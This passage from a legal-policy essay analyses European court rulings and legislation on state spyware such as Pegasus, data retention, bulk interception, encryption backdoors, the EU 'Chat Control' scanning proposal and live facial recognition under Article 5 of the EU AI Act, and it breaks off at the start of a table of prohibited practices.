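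The safeguards Tošić takes from the report concern the law governing the tool's use. Legislation must set clear limits on the executive's discretion, and authorities may not stretch "national security" beyond its natural meaning. They must also tell targets about the surveillance as soon as doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. The Commission's secretariat gathered information on which offences, people and periods national laws cover, what data officials may collect, who authorises and oversees the surveillance, and whether the target is told afterwards. Most of these are questions courts ask about wiretaps. None covers whether the software keeps a record that an inspector can check, which Ní Aoláin and Amnesty address.

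Other European bodies have also chosen regulation. The PACE rapporteur's report proposed that states refrain from using Pegasus-type spyware until the Venice Commission had found their surveillance laws fully in line with the European Convention on Human Rights. Each country could end this moratorium by reforming its law. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024), the European Media Freedom Act protects journalists' devices against spyware. A draft European Commission document described in heise's *EU Commission* rejected a complete ban but said that invoking national security does not by itself override EU law.

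Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to judging the software's design. In 2008, according to the Venice Commission's summary of the ruling, it set stricter limits on secret searches of stored data than on the interception of ongoing communication. Covert searches of a device generally require a direct and serious threat to life, freedom or crucial public interests. The court recognised that an agency that has broken into a device has already overcome the main obstacle to searching all of it. It therefore allowed the more lenient interception rules only where technical precautions and legal rules confined the software to ongoing communication, a requirement of limitability that predates Ní Aoláin's list by fifteen years.

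The court returned to the subject in two decisions published in August 2025. It treated police hacking of a device as a very serious interference even when they do so only to intercept ongoing messages, and struck down the power to do this for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found the rule on online searches in criminal cases unconstitutional on the formal ground that the legislature had not named one of the rights the rule restricts, but left the rule in force until the legislature replaces it. Neither decision found state spyware unlawful in itself.

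Two other constitutional courts have objected to particular powers. In a November 2023 decision that EDRi cites, the French Constitutional Council rejected a power to activate people's microphones and cameras remotely, though it let police activate devices to locate them. In December 2019 Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let police install software to read encrypted messages. According to Tošić, the court found that the measure would have affected many people and that the law did not reliably limit its use to sufficiently serious crimes, adequately protect privacy or guarantee effective independent oversight. A legislature could fix most of these defects. In 2024 the Austrian government proposed a new law, which epicenter.works' *Analysis Government Spyware Proposal 2024* examined, and parliament passed a revised version in July 2025.

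### How states have used these powers

The Dutch experience provides some evidence that regulated use can stay small. According to the Venice Commission's survey, Dutch police had authority to hack devices in 26 criminal investigations between March 2019 and March 2021, including cases of murder, drug trafficking and terrorism. In the vast majority, police used a commercial tool that the authorities have not publicly named, so outsiders cannot assess whether it could be limited or audited.

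Sweden introduced its law in 2020 for a trial period. An official inquiry in 2023 found that the authorities had used spyware more than expected. It concluded that spyware was an essential investigative tool and that the law should become permanent. This is some of the better evidence that spyware is necessary, since the inquiry reviewed actual practice. Still, frequent use does not show that less intrusive methods would have failed, and spyware was meant to be used only in exceptional cases.

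Germany's powers grew as well. A 2008 federal law allowed police hacking against international terrorism. A 2017 law extended it to 42 types of offence, including tax evasion and fraudulent asylum claims, and a 2021 law gave hacking powers to all 19 German intelligence services. The safeguards are still substantial. A court must normally approve the use of spyware in criminal cases, each order lasts at most a month, and a higher court decides on extensions after six months. The 2025 rulings cut back some of the expansion, eight years after the 2017 law. Germany therefore supports EDRi's fear that states will widen any exception, but also shows that a court can reverse part of the widening.

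Norwegian police have had a power of "data reading" since 2016. An academic critic argued that a third party should assess the software to prevent abuse. Assessing it before use would partly solve the problem with logs, because someone independent would know what the software can do before a judge approves it.

### A hypothetical narrow tool

Suppose police have software that breaks into a suspect's phone through an unfixed flaw, copies the messages in one app for ten days and logs every action. A judge approves its use in a murder case.

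The tool would not yet meet Ní Aoláin's requirements. It collects selected data, and it takes from the suspect's contacts only what they wrote in that app, which police could justify if they specifically needed the conversations. But it has no means of flagging or stopping misuse before the ten days end. The log would also have to be permanent and uneditable, and identify the maker and the customer. If the manufacturer added these features, the tool would pass her minimum test, though its use would still need a proper legal framework.

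Amnesty would not class the tool as highly invasive if the operator cannot widen its functions and an independent body can check the log. The tool would fall outside the proposed ban but under the moratorium, so the police could not use it until their country had safeguards that work in practice. If a software update could extend the copying to photos, Amnesty would have good grounds to say that the tool's functions cannot be limited and to include it in the ban.

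EDRi would prohibit the tool because it enters covertly through a vulnerability, compromises the device and reads messages. Any one of these functions is enough for prohibition, even with the ten-day limit and the log.

In the Venice Commission's view, the narrow scope would reduce surplus information but not eliminate it, because an app also holds messages unrelated to a murder. The Commission's verdict would depend mainly on the surrounding law, including whether the suspect eventually learns of the surveillance. The EDPS's proposed ban would probably not apply, because the tool lacks Pegasus's capability.

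The example leaves open which messages the software copies, and German law treats the possibilities differently. If the software copies only messages that the suspect sends or receives during the ten days, it resembles a wiretap, and a court could approve it for a crime as serious as murder. If it also copies old messages stored in the app, the rules for searching a device would fit better, and the ten-day limit would reduce the intrusion as little as a time limit does with Pegasus. A limitable tool therefore needs a restriction on how far back it reads as well as on how long it runs.

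The software at issue in Austria's 2019 ruling was also intended for the narrow purpose of reading messages, but the court still rejected the law because it lacked legal safeguards. A narrow design can make spyware mitigable, but the state must still provide those safeguards.

### *Brejza v. Poland*

The European Court of Human Rights now has an opportunity to rule on Pegasus itself. It is considering a complaint by Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish opposition politician, together with eight others. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU, 2025), the authorities monitored Brejza's phone with Pegasus, and his private information was used against him during an election campaign. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

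Amnesty's submission in the case asks the court to find that the European Convention requires a ban on highly invasive spyware. HCLU and three partner organisations focus on the weakness of judicial approval. HCLU argues that judges who spend long periods authorising surveillance may grow close to the agencies they supervise and treat approval as a formality. Even a perfectly designed tool would not solve this problem, since a compliant judge would still approve the wrong targets.

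The court could decide for Brejza without accepting Amnesty's argument. In May 2024, in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, it found three violations of the right to private life in Polish surveillance law, as TVN24's *Polish surveillance laws violate the right to privacy* reports. One concerned the general regime for secret surveillance by police and other services. The court could hold only that Brejza's surveillance took place under the same defective law, which would leave open whether any law could make Pegasus acceptable. If it instead found that Pegasus is unlawful because nobody can limit or audit it, other states would expect the court to apply that finding to them.

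Events in Poland lend some support to Amnesty's point about remedies. The government bought Pegasus in 2017 but acknowledged it only in January 2022, and a later public investigation found nearly 600 targets. Since April 2025 the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog has been asking prosecutors, the justice ministry and the anti-corruption bureau whom they targeted and on what scale (*Kogo inwigilowano Pegasusem?*, 2026). Polish courts have ruled on these requests five times, nearly always with a different outcome. The group won against the justice minister in November 2026, but it exhausted its options in Poland against the prosecutors and took that dispute to the European Court of Human Rights.

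A parliamentary committee of inquiry presented its report on Pegasus in autumn 2026. The Polish Supreme Court was meanwhile considering whether evidence obtained with Pegasus is lawful, but Rzeczpospolita's *Czy Pegasus jest legalny?* (2026) reported in October that the case would have to start again because the judge in charge was retiring.

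## Bulk interception and weakened encryption: opposite answers from the courts

Operators of Pegasus spyware choose their targets one phone at a time. Governments also use measures that affect everyone on a network, such as making phone companies keep records of all calls, copying the traffic on an international cable, or requiring a messaging service to decrypt its users' chats. Europe's two top courts have permitted some of these measures and rejected others, and the number of people affected does not explain the difference.

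### Records of everyone's communications

The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt mainly with *data retention*, the requirement that telecommunications companies store metadata in case the authorities need it later. The directive at issue in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) made them keep all traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The Court objected that this covered people without even a remote link to serious crime. The directive also set no objective test for when the authorities could look at the data, and did not require a court or other independent body to approve access.

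The Court treated these as failures of proportionality because the directive did not cover content. A year later, in paragraph 94 of *Schrems*, it held that general access to content compromises the essence of the right to private life. The absolute rule therefore applies to content, while access to metadata is still subject to a proportionality test.

Judges can easily apply the line between content and metadata, but it is a poor guide to how much a measure reveals. An investigator who sees calls to a cancer clinic and then to a lawyer who drafts wills learns a lot without listening to the calls. The Court said in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) that metadata is no less sensitive than content, yet it again found the essence of the right intact.

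*Tele2 Sverige* also held that states may not order general retention of traffic and location data to fight even serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by a French digital rights group of that name and others, the Court kept this seemingly categorical rule but listed several kinds of general retention that states could still order. A second judgment with the same name, in April 2024, relaxed the conditions for retaining IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

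| Data that companies may have to keep on everyone | Aims that can justify it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security | A serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit, which the state can extend; review by a court or independent body |
| IP addresses of internet connections | National security and serious crime; since 2024, crime in general | A limited period; for ordinary crime, strict separation from other data |
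| Users' names and other identity details | Crime in general | No special time limit |

The 2024 case concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted works online. In 2020 the Court had treated general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference, because someone could use them to reconstruct a person's browsing. In 2024 it said the interference need not be serious if companies store the addresses so separately from other data that nobody can draw precise conclusions about private lives. Under that condition, fighting copyright infringement could justify retaining them.

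Those who think the limit has eroded can point to France, where the highest administrative court accepted in April 2021 that the terrorist threat justified general retention. The government renewed the order in the following years. An exception for temporary threats can last as long as a government can persuade a court that the threat continues.

The case law looks more like refinement. *Digital Rights Ireland* did not say that general retention could never be made lawful, and *Tele2 Sverige* was about crime, so the Court had not yet ruled on retention to counter a serious threat to national security. In 2022 it refused to let police investigate serious crime with data that companies were keeping for national security. The 2024 ruling on IP addresses did loosen the rules, but it added a new technical condition. The ban on general retention always depended on the state's aim, so it gives way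 when a state presents a weightier one. The essence rule has not changed, but it never protected metadata.

### Why bulk interception is not unlawful in itself

In *bulk interception*, an intelligence agency copies all the traffic, both content and metadata, on certain cables or other communication links, called bearers. Computers then search the copies using selectors, either "strong" ones such as email addresses or more complex queries. Analysts examine the matches, and the agency stores or shares the results.

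The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) is the leading judgment on bulk interception. The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, declined to rule that the practice is always unlawful. It reasoned that states face threats from networks that organise online and have the technology to avoid detection, so the decision to run a bulk interception system falls within the *margin of appreciation*, the room for judgment that the court leaves to governments.

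The Grand Chamber also thought that bulk interception serves a different purpose from a wiretap. Police tap the phone of someone they already suspect, whereas agencies use bulk interception mostly for foreign intelligence and to detect cyberattacks and terrorist plots early. Often the agencies do not yet know whom they are looking for, or the person is abroad and out of reach of other methods. Reasonable suspicion against an individual, a basic requirement for wiretaps, therefore makes less sense as a requirement for bulk interception.

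This argument assumes that bulk interception finds threats that other methods miss, but the evidence for that is mixed at best. In a 2015 resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said that, according to independent reviews in the United States, mass surveillance did not appear to have helped prevent terrorist attacks.

The Grand Chamber rejected the idea that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. Metadata can reveal a person's contacts and movements even when the content is encrypted. The Grand Chamber said that courts should test the collection of both against the same safeguards, whereas the Court of Justice distinguishes between content and metadata.

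### End-to-end safeguards and the United Kingdom's defeat

The Grand Chamber saw the intrusion as growing at each stage. A computer that copies and immediately discards a message intrudes less than an analyst who reads it. The court therefore required what it called *end-to-end safeguards*, controls that cover the whole process (the term has nothing to do with end-to-end encryption):

- At each stage, the authorities must assess whether the measure is necessary and proportionate.
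- A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start. It need not be a court, but it must know the purpose and which bearers the agency is likely to use. The authorisation must at least identify the types of selectors.
- If a selector is linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it needs it, and someone must separately verify the reasons before anyone uses it.
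- An independent authority must supervise the operation, using detailed records that the agency keeps.
- Anyone who suspects surveillance must be able to complain to an independent body. The state need not notify people if they can complain without a notice.

The United Kingdom failed on the second and third of these. The Secretary of State, a government minister, issued the warrants. The applications did not list the categories of selectors the agency would use. Analysts had to record why they needed each selector, but selectors linked to known individuals did not need prior approval.

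Other parts of the system impressed the judges. The commissioner who oversaw interception had inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 percent of those in force at the end of the year, and a special tribunal heard complaints from anyone who suspected surveillance. But good supervision afterwards did not make up for the missing controls at the start. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the bulk interception system, according to its press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

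All three faults were procedural, so the UK could keep the capability despite losing the case. Parliament had already replaced the system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which an independent judicial commissioner must approve bulk warrants. In the terms used for spyware, the Grand Chamber treated bulk interception as mitigable but found the UK's mitigation inadequate.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque of the Grand Chamber wrote in a separate opinion that the judgment had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. His worry is reasonable, because once a court accepts collection on this scale in principle, later cases will mostly be about paperwork and approvals, which a government can improve without collecting any less.

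### *Podchasov v. Russia*: a weakness that reaches everyone

Three years later the same court rejected a measure nominally aimed at only six people. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all communications for six months and the metadata for a year, to give the security services access to this data, and to supply whatever they needed to decrypt messages. In July 2017 the Federal Security Service (FSB) demanded that Telegram help it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. The demand listed their phone numbers and referred to six court decisions.

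All six had switched on Telegram's "secret chats", which use *end-to-end encryption*. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock the messages, so the company has no key to hand over. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken encryption for all users. A Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not the target of the demand, complained that it affected him too.

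The European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) follows his argument step by step. To read the six users' secret chats, the FSB needed Telegram to change how its encryption worked. One group that intervened in the case said Telegram would have to start storing its users' private keys. Another, Privacy International, said Telegram would have to issue a software update that it could not limit to particular users. Either change would weaken encryption for millions of people in addition to the six suspects.

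The Russian government replied that it wanted data on only six phone numbers and had judicial approval. It also said that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg in 2017. But it offered nothing to refute the claim that the technical change would affect everyone, so the court accepted it.

According to the court, a backdoor would apparently make general surveillance of private messages technically possible, and criminals could exploit it. The court acknowledged that encryption can hamper investigations but noted calls for other ways to access messages. It concluded that the duty to decrypt "risks amounting to a requirement" that services weaken encryption for all users, and was therefore disproportionate.

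The court reached this conclusion because the measure cannot be confined to suspects. Even if a judge limits whose messages the FSB may read, encryption becomes weaker for everyone who uses the service. The court could have avoided this question, because it also found, as it had in *Roman Zakharov* in 2015, that Russian law lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. For example, the security services had direct remote access to stored communications and did not have to show anyone a warrant. But the court's reasoning on decryption does not depend on these faults, so honest officials and strict judges would not have solved the problem.

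Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) argues that the judgment makes clear that governments cannot justify weakening all citizens' encryption, and that it sends a message to other European governments. That reading is fair, but it makes the judgment sound firmer than it is. The court said the measures "allegedly" could not be limited to individuals. Its factual premise also rests partly on Russia's failure to contest it, and another government might bring technical experts to dispute it.

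Such a government might point to a 2018 proposal by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They suggested that a messaging service could silently add the authorities to a suspect's chat as an extra participant. The encryption would remain unbroken, and officials would see only the suspect's conversations. However, the app would have to be able to hide a participant from its users, and the company would need the power to add one. A criminal or a foreign agency that gained control of that power could use it against anyone, so the proposal answers only part of the court's concern.

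At the end of the judgment, the court found that the Russian legislation impaired the essence of the right to private life in so far as it allowed general access to the content of communications "without sufficient safeguards". *Schrems* has no such qualification. This qualification makes the ruling consistent with *Big Brother Watch*, in which the court had accepted the bulk interception of content under strict controls. But if better safeguards can keep the essence intact, the essence is hardly a fixed core, which supports Scarcello's view. The wording also means that the court rejected the decryption duty as disproportionate and did not separately find that the duty by itself violated the essence.

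### Why one failed and the other could pass

Like weakened encryption, bulk interception cannot be confined to suspects, because the agency copies the messages of everyone whose traffic travels on the chosen cable. The courts' opposite answers are consistent mainly because the danger comes from different people in each case.

The main danger of bulk interception is that the agency will look at too much or misuse what it finds. Legal safeguards can limit this danger because the agency has to obey the law and a supervisor can inspect its records. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could also exploit a backdoor. Legal safeguards do not restrain them, and Russia did not show that any technical safeguard could keep them out.

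The contrast is imperfect, because thieves can also steal intercepted messages or stored metadata, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court of Justice counted the risk of unlawful access against the directive. But an agency can protect a database, keep less in it and delete it. British agencies told the Grand Chamber that when they searched only by strong selectors, they immediately discarded everything that did not match. A weakness in a messaging app, by contrast, remains on users' phones for as long as the company must be able to decrypt messages.

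The cases also differed in what alternatives the state had. The Grand Chamber accepted that other surveillance methods could not reach some people abroad. In *Podchasov*, the FSB already had six phone numbers, so it could have tried to get those users' messages in other ways.

### Spyware as the alternative to a backdoor

Some of those other ways involve spyware. The court in *Podchasov* referred to an explanation of alternative methods by the European Information Society Institute, one of the groups that intervened. The methods included examining seized devices and guessing or obtaining a participant's private key. They also included using vulnerabilities in the target's software and "sending an implant to targeted devices", both of which Pegasus does.

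EU Reporter's *European Court of Human Rights bans weakening of secure end-to-endencryption* presents software flaws and implants as examples of solutions cited in the judgment. This overstates the judgment, in which the court only referred readers to the institute's explanation and did not say that any method listed there would be lawful. The court also pointed to a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which suggests better-resourced police work, undercover operations, metadata analysis and international cooperation. A state could therefore give up both backdoors and spyware and still have several of the alternatives the court cited.

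In favor of targeted hacking, the institute argued that breaking into devices one at a time is expensive and laborious, which forces the authorities to set priorities. A backdoor makes each additional search cheap. But the advantage of targeted hacking shrinks if a company like NSO sells access as a service, since the customer then needs little skill of its own.

EDRi rejects the choice between spyware and backdoors as a "false dichotomy". By its account, some people defend spyware as better targeted, while others defend backdoors as easier to regulate than spyware from foreign companies. EDRi argues that both methods exploit or even create technical vulnerabilities, and so undermine everyone's security, and it considers them equally disproportionate.

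EDRi is right that the reasoning in *Podchasov* extends beyond backdoors. An unfixed flaw, like a backdoor, creates a risk that a warrant cannot limit to the suspect. The judgment also quotes the Parliamentary Assembly's 2015 resolution, which called for a strict prohibition on backdoors and on techniques that exploit existing security weaknesses. The Assembly later accepted the use of Pegasus-type spyware as a last resort in exceptional situations.

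Spyware and legally required backdoors create different risks, though. A law that requires a backdoor puts a weakness into a product and prevents the company from removing it. Spyware usually relies on a flaw that already existed, and the manufacturer can fix it once someone finds it. Keeping the flaw secret leaves other users exposed for longer, and the extra time could be short or long. For the target, however, spyware is more invasive, because a backdoor in Telegram exposes Telegram messages while Pegasus exposes the whole phone. A court that applied *Podchasov* to spyware would have to decide how much keeping flaws secret adds to everyone's risk, and the judgment provides no method for doing so.

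### The EU proposal on scanning private messages

EU lawmakers are now arguing over a measure that raises all of these issues. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which critics call "Chat Control". *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the original plan covered end-to-end encrypted messages. It relied on *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's own device checks content before the app encrypts it. Parliament rejected that part, and the member states did too after years of negotiation.

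Two months after the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities warned in a joint opinion that client-side scanning would probably lead to substantial, untargeted access to unencrypted content on people's devices. They also thought that general access to messages in order to detect adults soliciting children was more likely to affect the essence of the right to privacy. The Strasbourg court quoted this opinion in *Podchasov*.

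The present dispute is mostly about voluntary scanning. A temporary law lets companies check unencrypted messages for abuse material without an official order. The EU renewed it in July 2026, and CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that it allows scanning until 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages this way, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). The member states and the Commission want to make the permission permanent. Parliament wants to replace it with mandatory searches that look only for known material, target particular users and require a judge's approval.

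*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports the governments' positions from a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine countries want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child online for sexual abuse). Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary called grooming a red line.

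The three kinds of search intrude to different degrees. Software can find known images by comparing files with a database of confirmed material, a technique that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, calls effective and privacy-preserving. Software that looks for grooming has to interpret people's messages, which comes much closer to general access to content.

Parliament's position follows from the idea that surveillance should be confined to suspects. On an unencrypted service the company can read the messages, so a judge can order it to search only certain accounts. Supporters of general scanning can reply, using the reasoning of *Big Brother Watch*, that authorities can name only the suspects they already know about, and that scanning may reveal others. Whether this justifies scanning everyone depends on how many offenders the scans find and how often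 they flag innocent people. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission's own assessment is inconclusive on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

Encrypted messages are harder to scan lawfully. The institutions had provisionally agreed by June to leave them out of the rules on voluntary scanning, but Reuter reports that a leaked text from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, would remove this express protection. The German bar association warns that the change could permit client-side scanning. Cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that this technique amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

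Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, said after *Podchasov* that client-side scanning was "clearly illegal". His argument is strong against the Commission's original plan, which would have compelled companies to scan, though the court has not ruled on client-side scanning. It is weaker against voluntary scanning, because the court held Russia responsible for what Telegram stored on the ground that Russian law required the storage. A European government could say that it merely permits companies to scan. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German bar association, replies that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. His reply is stronger if companies are pressured to volunteer. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) says that the Council's November 2025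 position would reward or penalise services according to whether they scan.

In late September, negotiators failed to agree on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). On 1 December, Breyer publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, by contrast, has told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk unless the parties agree "without delay" (O'Keeffe, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, 2026).

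The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary law, which does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, will continue to apply until 3 April 2028.

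## Live facial recognition and the AI practices the EU prohibits

A facial recognition camera has to analyse the face of everyone who walks past to find one wanted person, much as message scanning examines everyone's chats to find a few offenders. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights considered this technology and systems that score citizens, predict crime or claim to read emotions in the 2021 report on privacy and AI (A/HRC/48/31). EU lawmakers were debating the same practices at the time and later prohibited or restricted many of them in Article 5 of the AI Act.

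### When the High Commissioner would stop an AI system

According to paragraph 39 of the UN report, some measures, such as indiscriminate data retention, fail the tests of necessity and proportionality outright. Under paragraph 45, legislators should prohibit AI technologies or uses that fail these tests. The paragraph also rules out uses that inherently conflict with the prohibition of discrimination, such as systems that sort people into groups on prohibited grounds. A state does not need to weigh the benefits of such uses.

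Under paragraph 49, companies as well as states should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm a system may do and finding ways to prevent or reduce it. If they find that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights because of "a lack of meaningful avenues to mitigate harms", they should not pursue it further. This test is close to the definition of an inherently unsafe capability, but the High Commissioner applies it to a form of use, so a company could abandon one application and keep the model behind it.

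Under paragraph 56, states should avoid using systems that could do material harm to human rights and that nobody can meaningfully audit. Amnesty applies a similar test to spyware, which is hard to audit because vendors choose to hide what it does. Machine-learning systems can also be hard to audit because they can find patterns that even their makers struggle to explain.

The paragraph does not define a meaningful audit. If auditors must be able to explain each decision, the rule excludes many of the AI systems now in use. If they only have to measure how often a system errs and for whom, most systems could pass, including facial recognition. The High Commissioner considers explanations most necessary where AI helps to decide court cases or access to essential social services, which suggests a stricter audit for those uses than for others.

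These rules lead to a ban on social scoring by governments and a moratorium on live facial recognition. The reason given for the moratorium in paragraph 45 is that assessing and addressing risks can take time, which suggests that the problems may be temporary. Some may be, since software that misidentifies members of certain groups more often may improve. But better accuracy worsens another problem, raised in paragraph 27, which is that the technology lets authorities systematically identify and track people in public, leaving them unable to go about their lives unobserved.

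The moratorium can still address tracking, because its conditions include compliance with privacy and data protection standards as well as accuracy. If no system that scans whole crowds can meet those standards, the moratorium will amount to a permanent ban. The High Commissioner did not decide whether any can, and welcomed efforts both to limit and to ban the technology.

### The General Assembly's call

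On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI. The resolution called on all member states and others involved to stop or avoid using an AI system if nobody can operate it in a way that complies with international human rights law, or if it creates "undue risks" for people's rights. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text, which passed without a vote, as Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

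The resolution accepts that safeguards may not be enough for some AI systems, but that clause does not name any such system or specify who decides that compliance is impossible, what evidence is needed, or how much risk is undue. The clause refers only to use, so a company could still develop and sell a system that no state should operate. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one does not cover military AI.

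*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) presents the clause as part of an emerging consensus that some AI prohibitions are essential. That consensus is real but weak, because a government can support the clause while believing that all its own systems comply. The paper's more practical point is that impact assessments have no real consequence unless they can conclude that a project should not go ahead. Environmental impact assessments routinely allow for that conclusion. Paragraph 49 of the UN report does too, provided that whoever carries out the assessment is willing to reach it.

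### The European call for a general ban on facial recognition in public

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a digital template, compares it with stored templates and estimates how likely each is to belong to the same person. It can work live, as people walk past a camera, or later on recordings. Small error rates matter when the software scans crowds. If it wrongly flags one face in 10,000 at a station with 200,000 passengers a day, it will flag about 20 innocent people daily. If one wanted person passes through each week, nearly every alert will be false.

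In June 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a joint opinion on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. The ban would apply to both shops and the police, and would cover the recognition of faces, gait and voices, whether live or recorded.

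The two bodies argued that such a system processes the data of an indiscriminate and disproportionate number of people to identify only a few, and that it would severely and irreversibly affect people's expectation of being anonymous in public. Neither objection depends on the system making errors. Requiring a warrant would not solve the first problem, because even if a judge decides whose face the police look for, the system still has to analyse every other face the camera captures.

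The High Commissioner cited this opinion three months later but recommended only a moratorium. In 2022, the High Commissioner also relied on the EDPS's analysis of Pegasus but did not endorse the ban it proposed. The difference may come partly from their audiences. The High Commissioner addresses every government, and each can see from a moratorium's conditions what it would have to change.

### *Glukhin v. Russia*

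The European Court of Human Rights considered police facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The figure held a banner about the man's case. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and, according to Glukhin, used facial recognition to identify him. They arrested him in the metro a week after the journey, and he said live facial recognition cameras had located him there. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

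The Russian government neither admitted nor clearly denied using facial recognition. Russian law did not require the police to record its use or tell the person concerned, so Glukhin could hardly have proved it. The Strasbourg court accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly. Targets of Pegasus have the same difficulty with evidence, and one way for a court to deal with it is to draw the inference against a state that keeps no records.

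The court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called facial recognition highly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for live use. The Russian authorities did not come close to meeting that standard, since the offence was minor and the protest peaceful and harmless. The court concluded that using the technology against someone exercising his freedom of expression in this way was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

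That language is as strong as anything the EDPS wrote about Pegasus, but it concerns one kind of use. The court declined to judge facial recognition in general, and it accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. It said that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. Requiring the highest justification implies that some cases will meet it, so *Glukhin* treats the technology much as *Big Brother Watch* treated bulk interception.

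### How a proposed ban became a permission with conditions

The Commission's draft of April 2021 prohibited the police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in a long list of offences. The member states wanted to keep exceptions of this kind, but in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that had no exceptions and would also have applied to private companies. When the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023, Parliament gave up the complete ban but obtained a shorter list of offences and stricter conditions.

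Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act forbids live "remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
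- to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in the country concerned.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must limit when and where they use it, assess its impact on fundamental rights beforehand and register it in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may be based on the system's output alone.

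Each member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and it can adopt stricter rules or allow none of them. The default is therefore still a ban. But the paragraph bans only use, whereas the Act's other prohibitions also ban putting a system on the market. A company can sell live facial recognition in the EU, and a police force can install it on every street before a judge has approved any search.

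The exceptions need permanent equipment, because a force that wants to find an abducted child within an hour must already have cameras in place. As with spyware kept for one emergency in ten years, the capability exists the whole time, and only the rules and the people who apply them prevent wider use. But an idle camera network does less harm than an unfixed flaw in a phone, because it does not leave other people's devices open to attack. The main danger comes from the operator, whose records an inspector can check if the law requires the operator to keep them. By the reasoning in *Big Brother Watch*, this favours strict conditions over a ban.

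The objection about innocent passers-by remains. Software can delete non-matching faces within a fraction of a second, which reduces the intrusion considerably. But someone on the way to a demonstration cannot see whether the system deletes the data or whose faces are on the list, and may stay at home out of fear. Safeguards inside the system do little to reduce that fear unless people trust those who run it.

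In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies like Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attendance was only a minor offence. None of the aims for which Article 5(1)(h) allows live identification covers this. If police compare recordings with a database some time later, however, the ban does not apply, and the Act treats the system as high-risk instead. The ban's reach therefore depends on the definition of live identification, which the Act says happens "without a significant delay", a phrase that leaves room for argument. The ruling in *Glukhin* does not have this gap, because the police in that case first used the software on pictures from the internet, and the court gave more weight to the purpose of the identification than to its speed.

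### What the rest of Article 5 forbids

The Act prohibited eight practices when it passed in 2024, and the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The other seven are in the table.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | Examples of what stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary advertising and persuasion |
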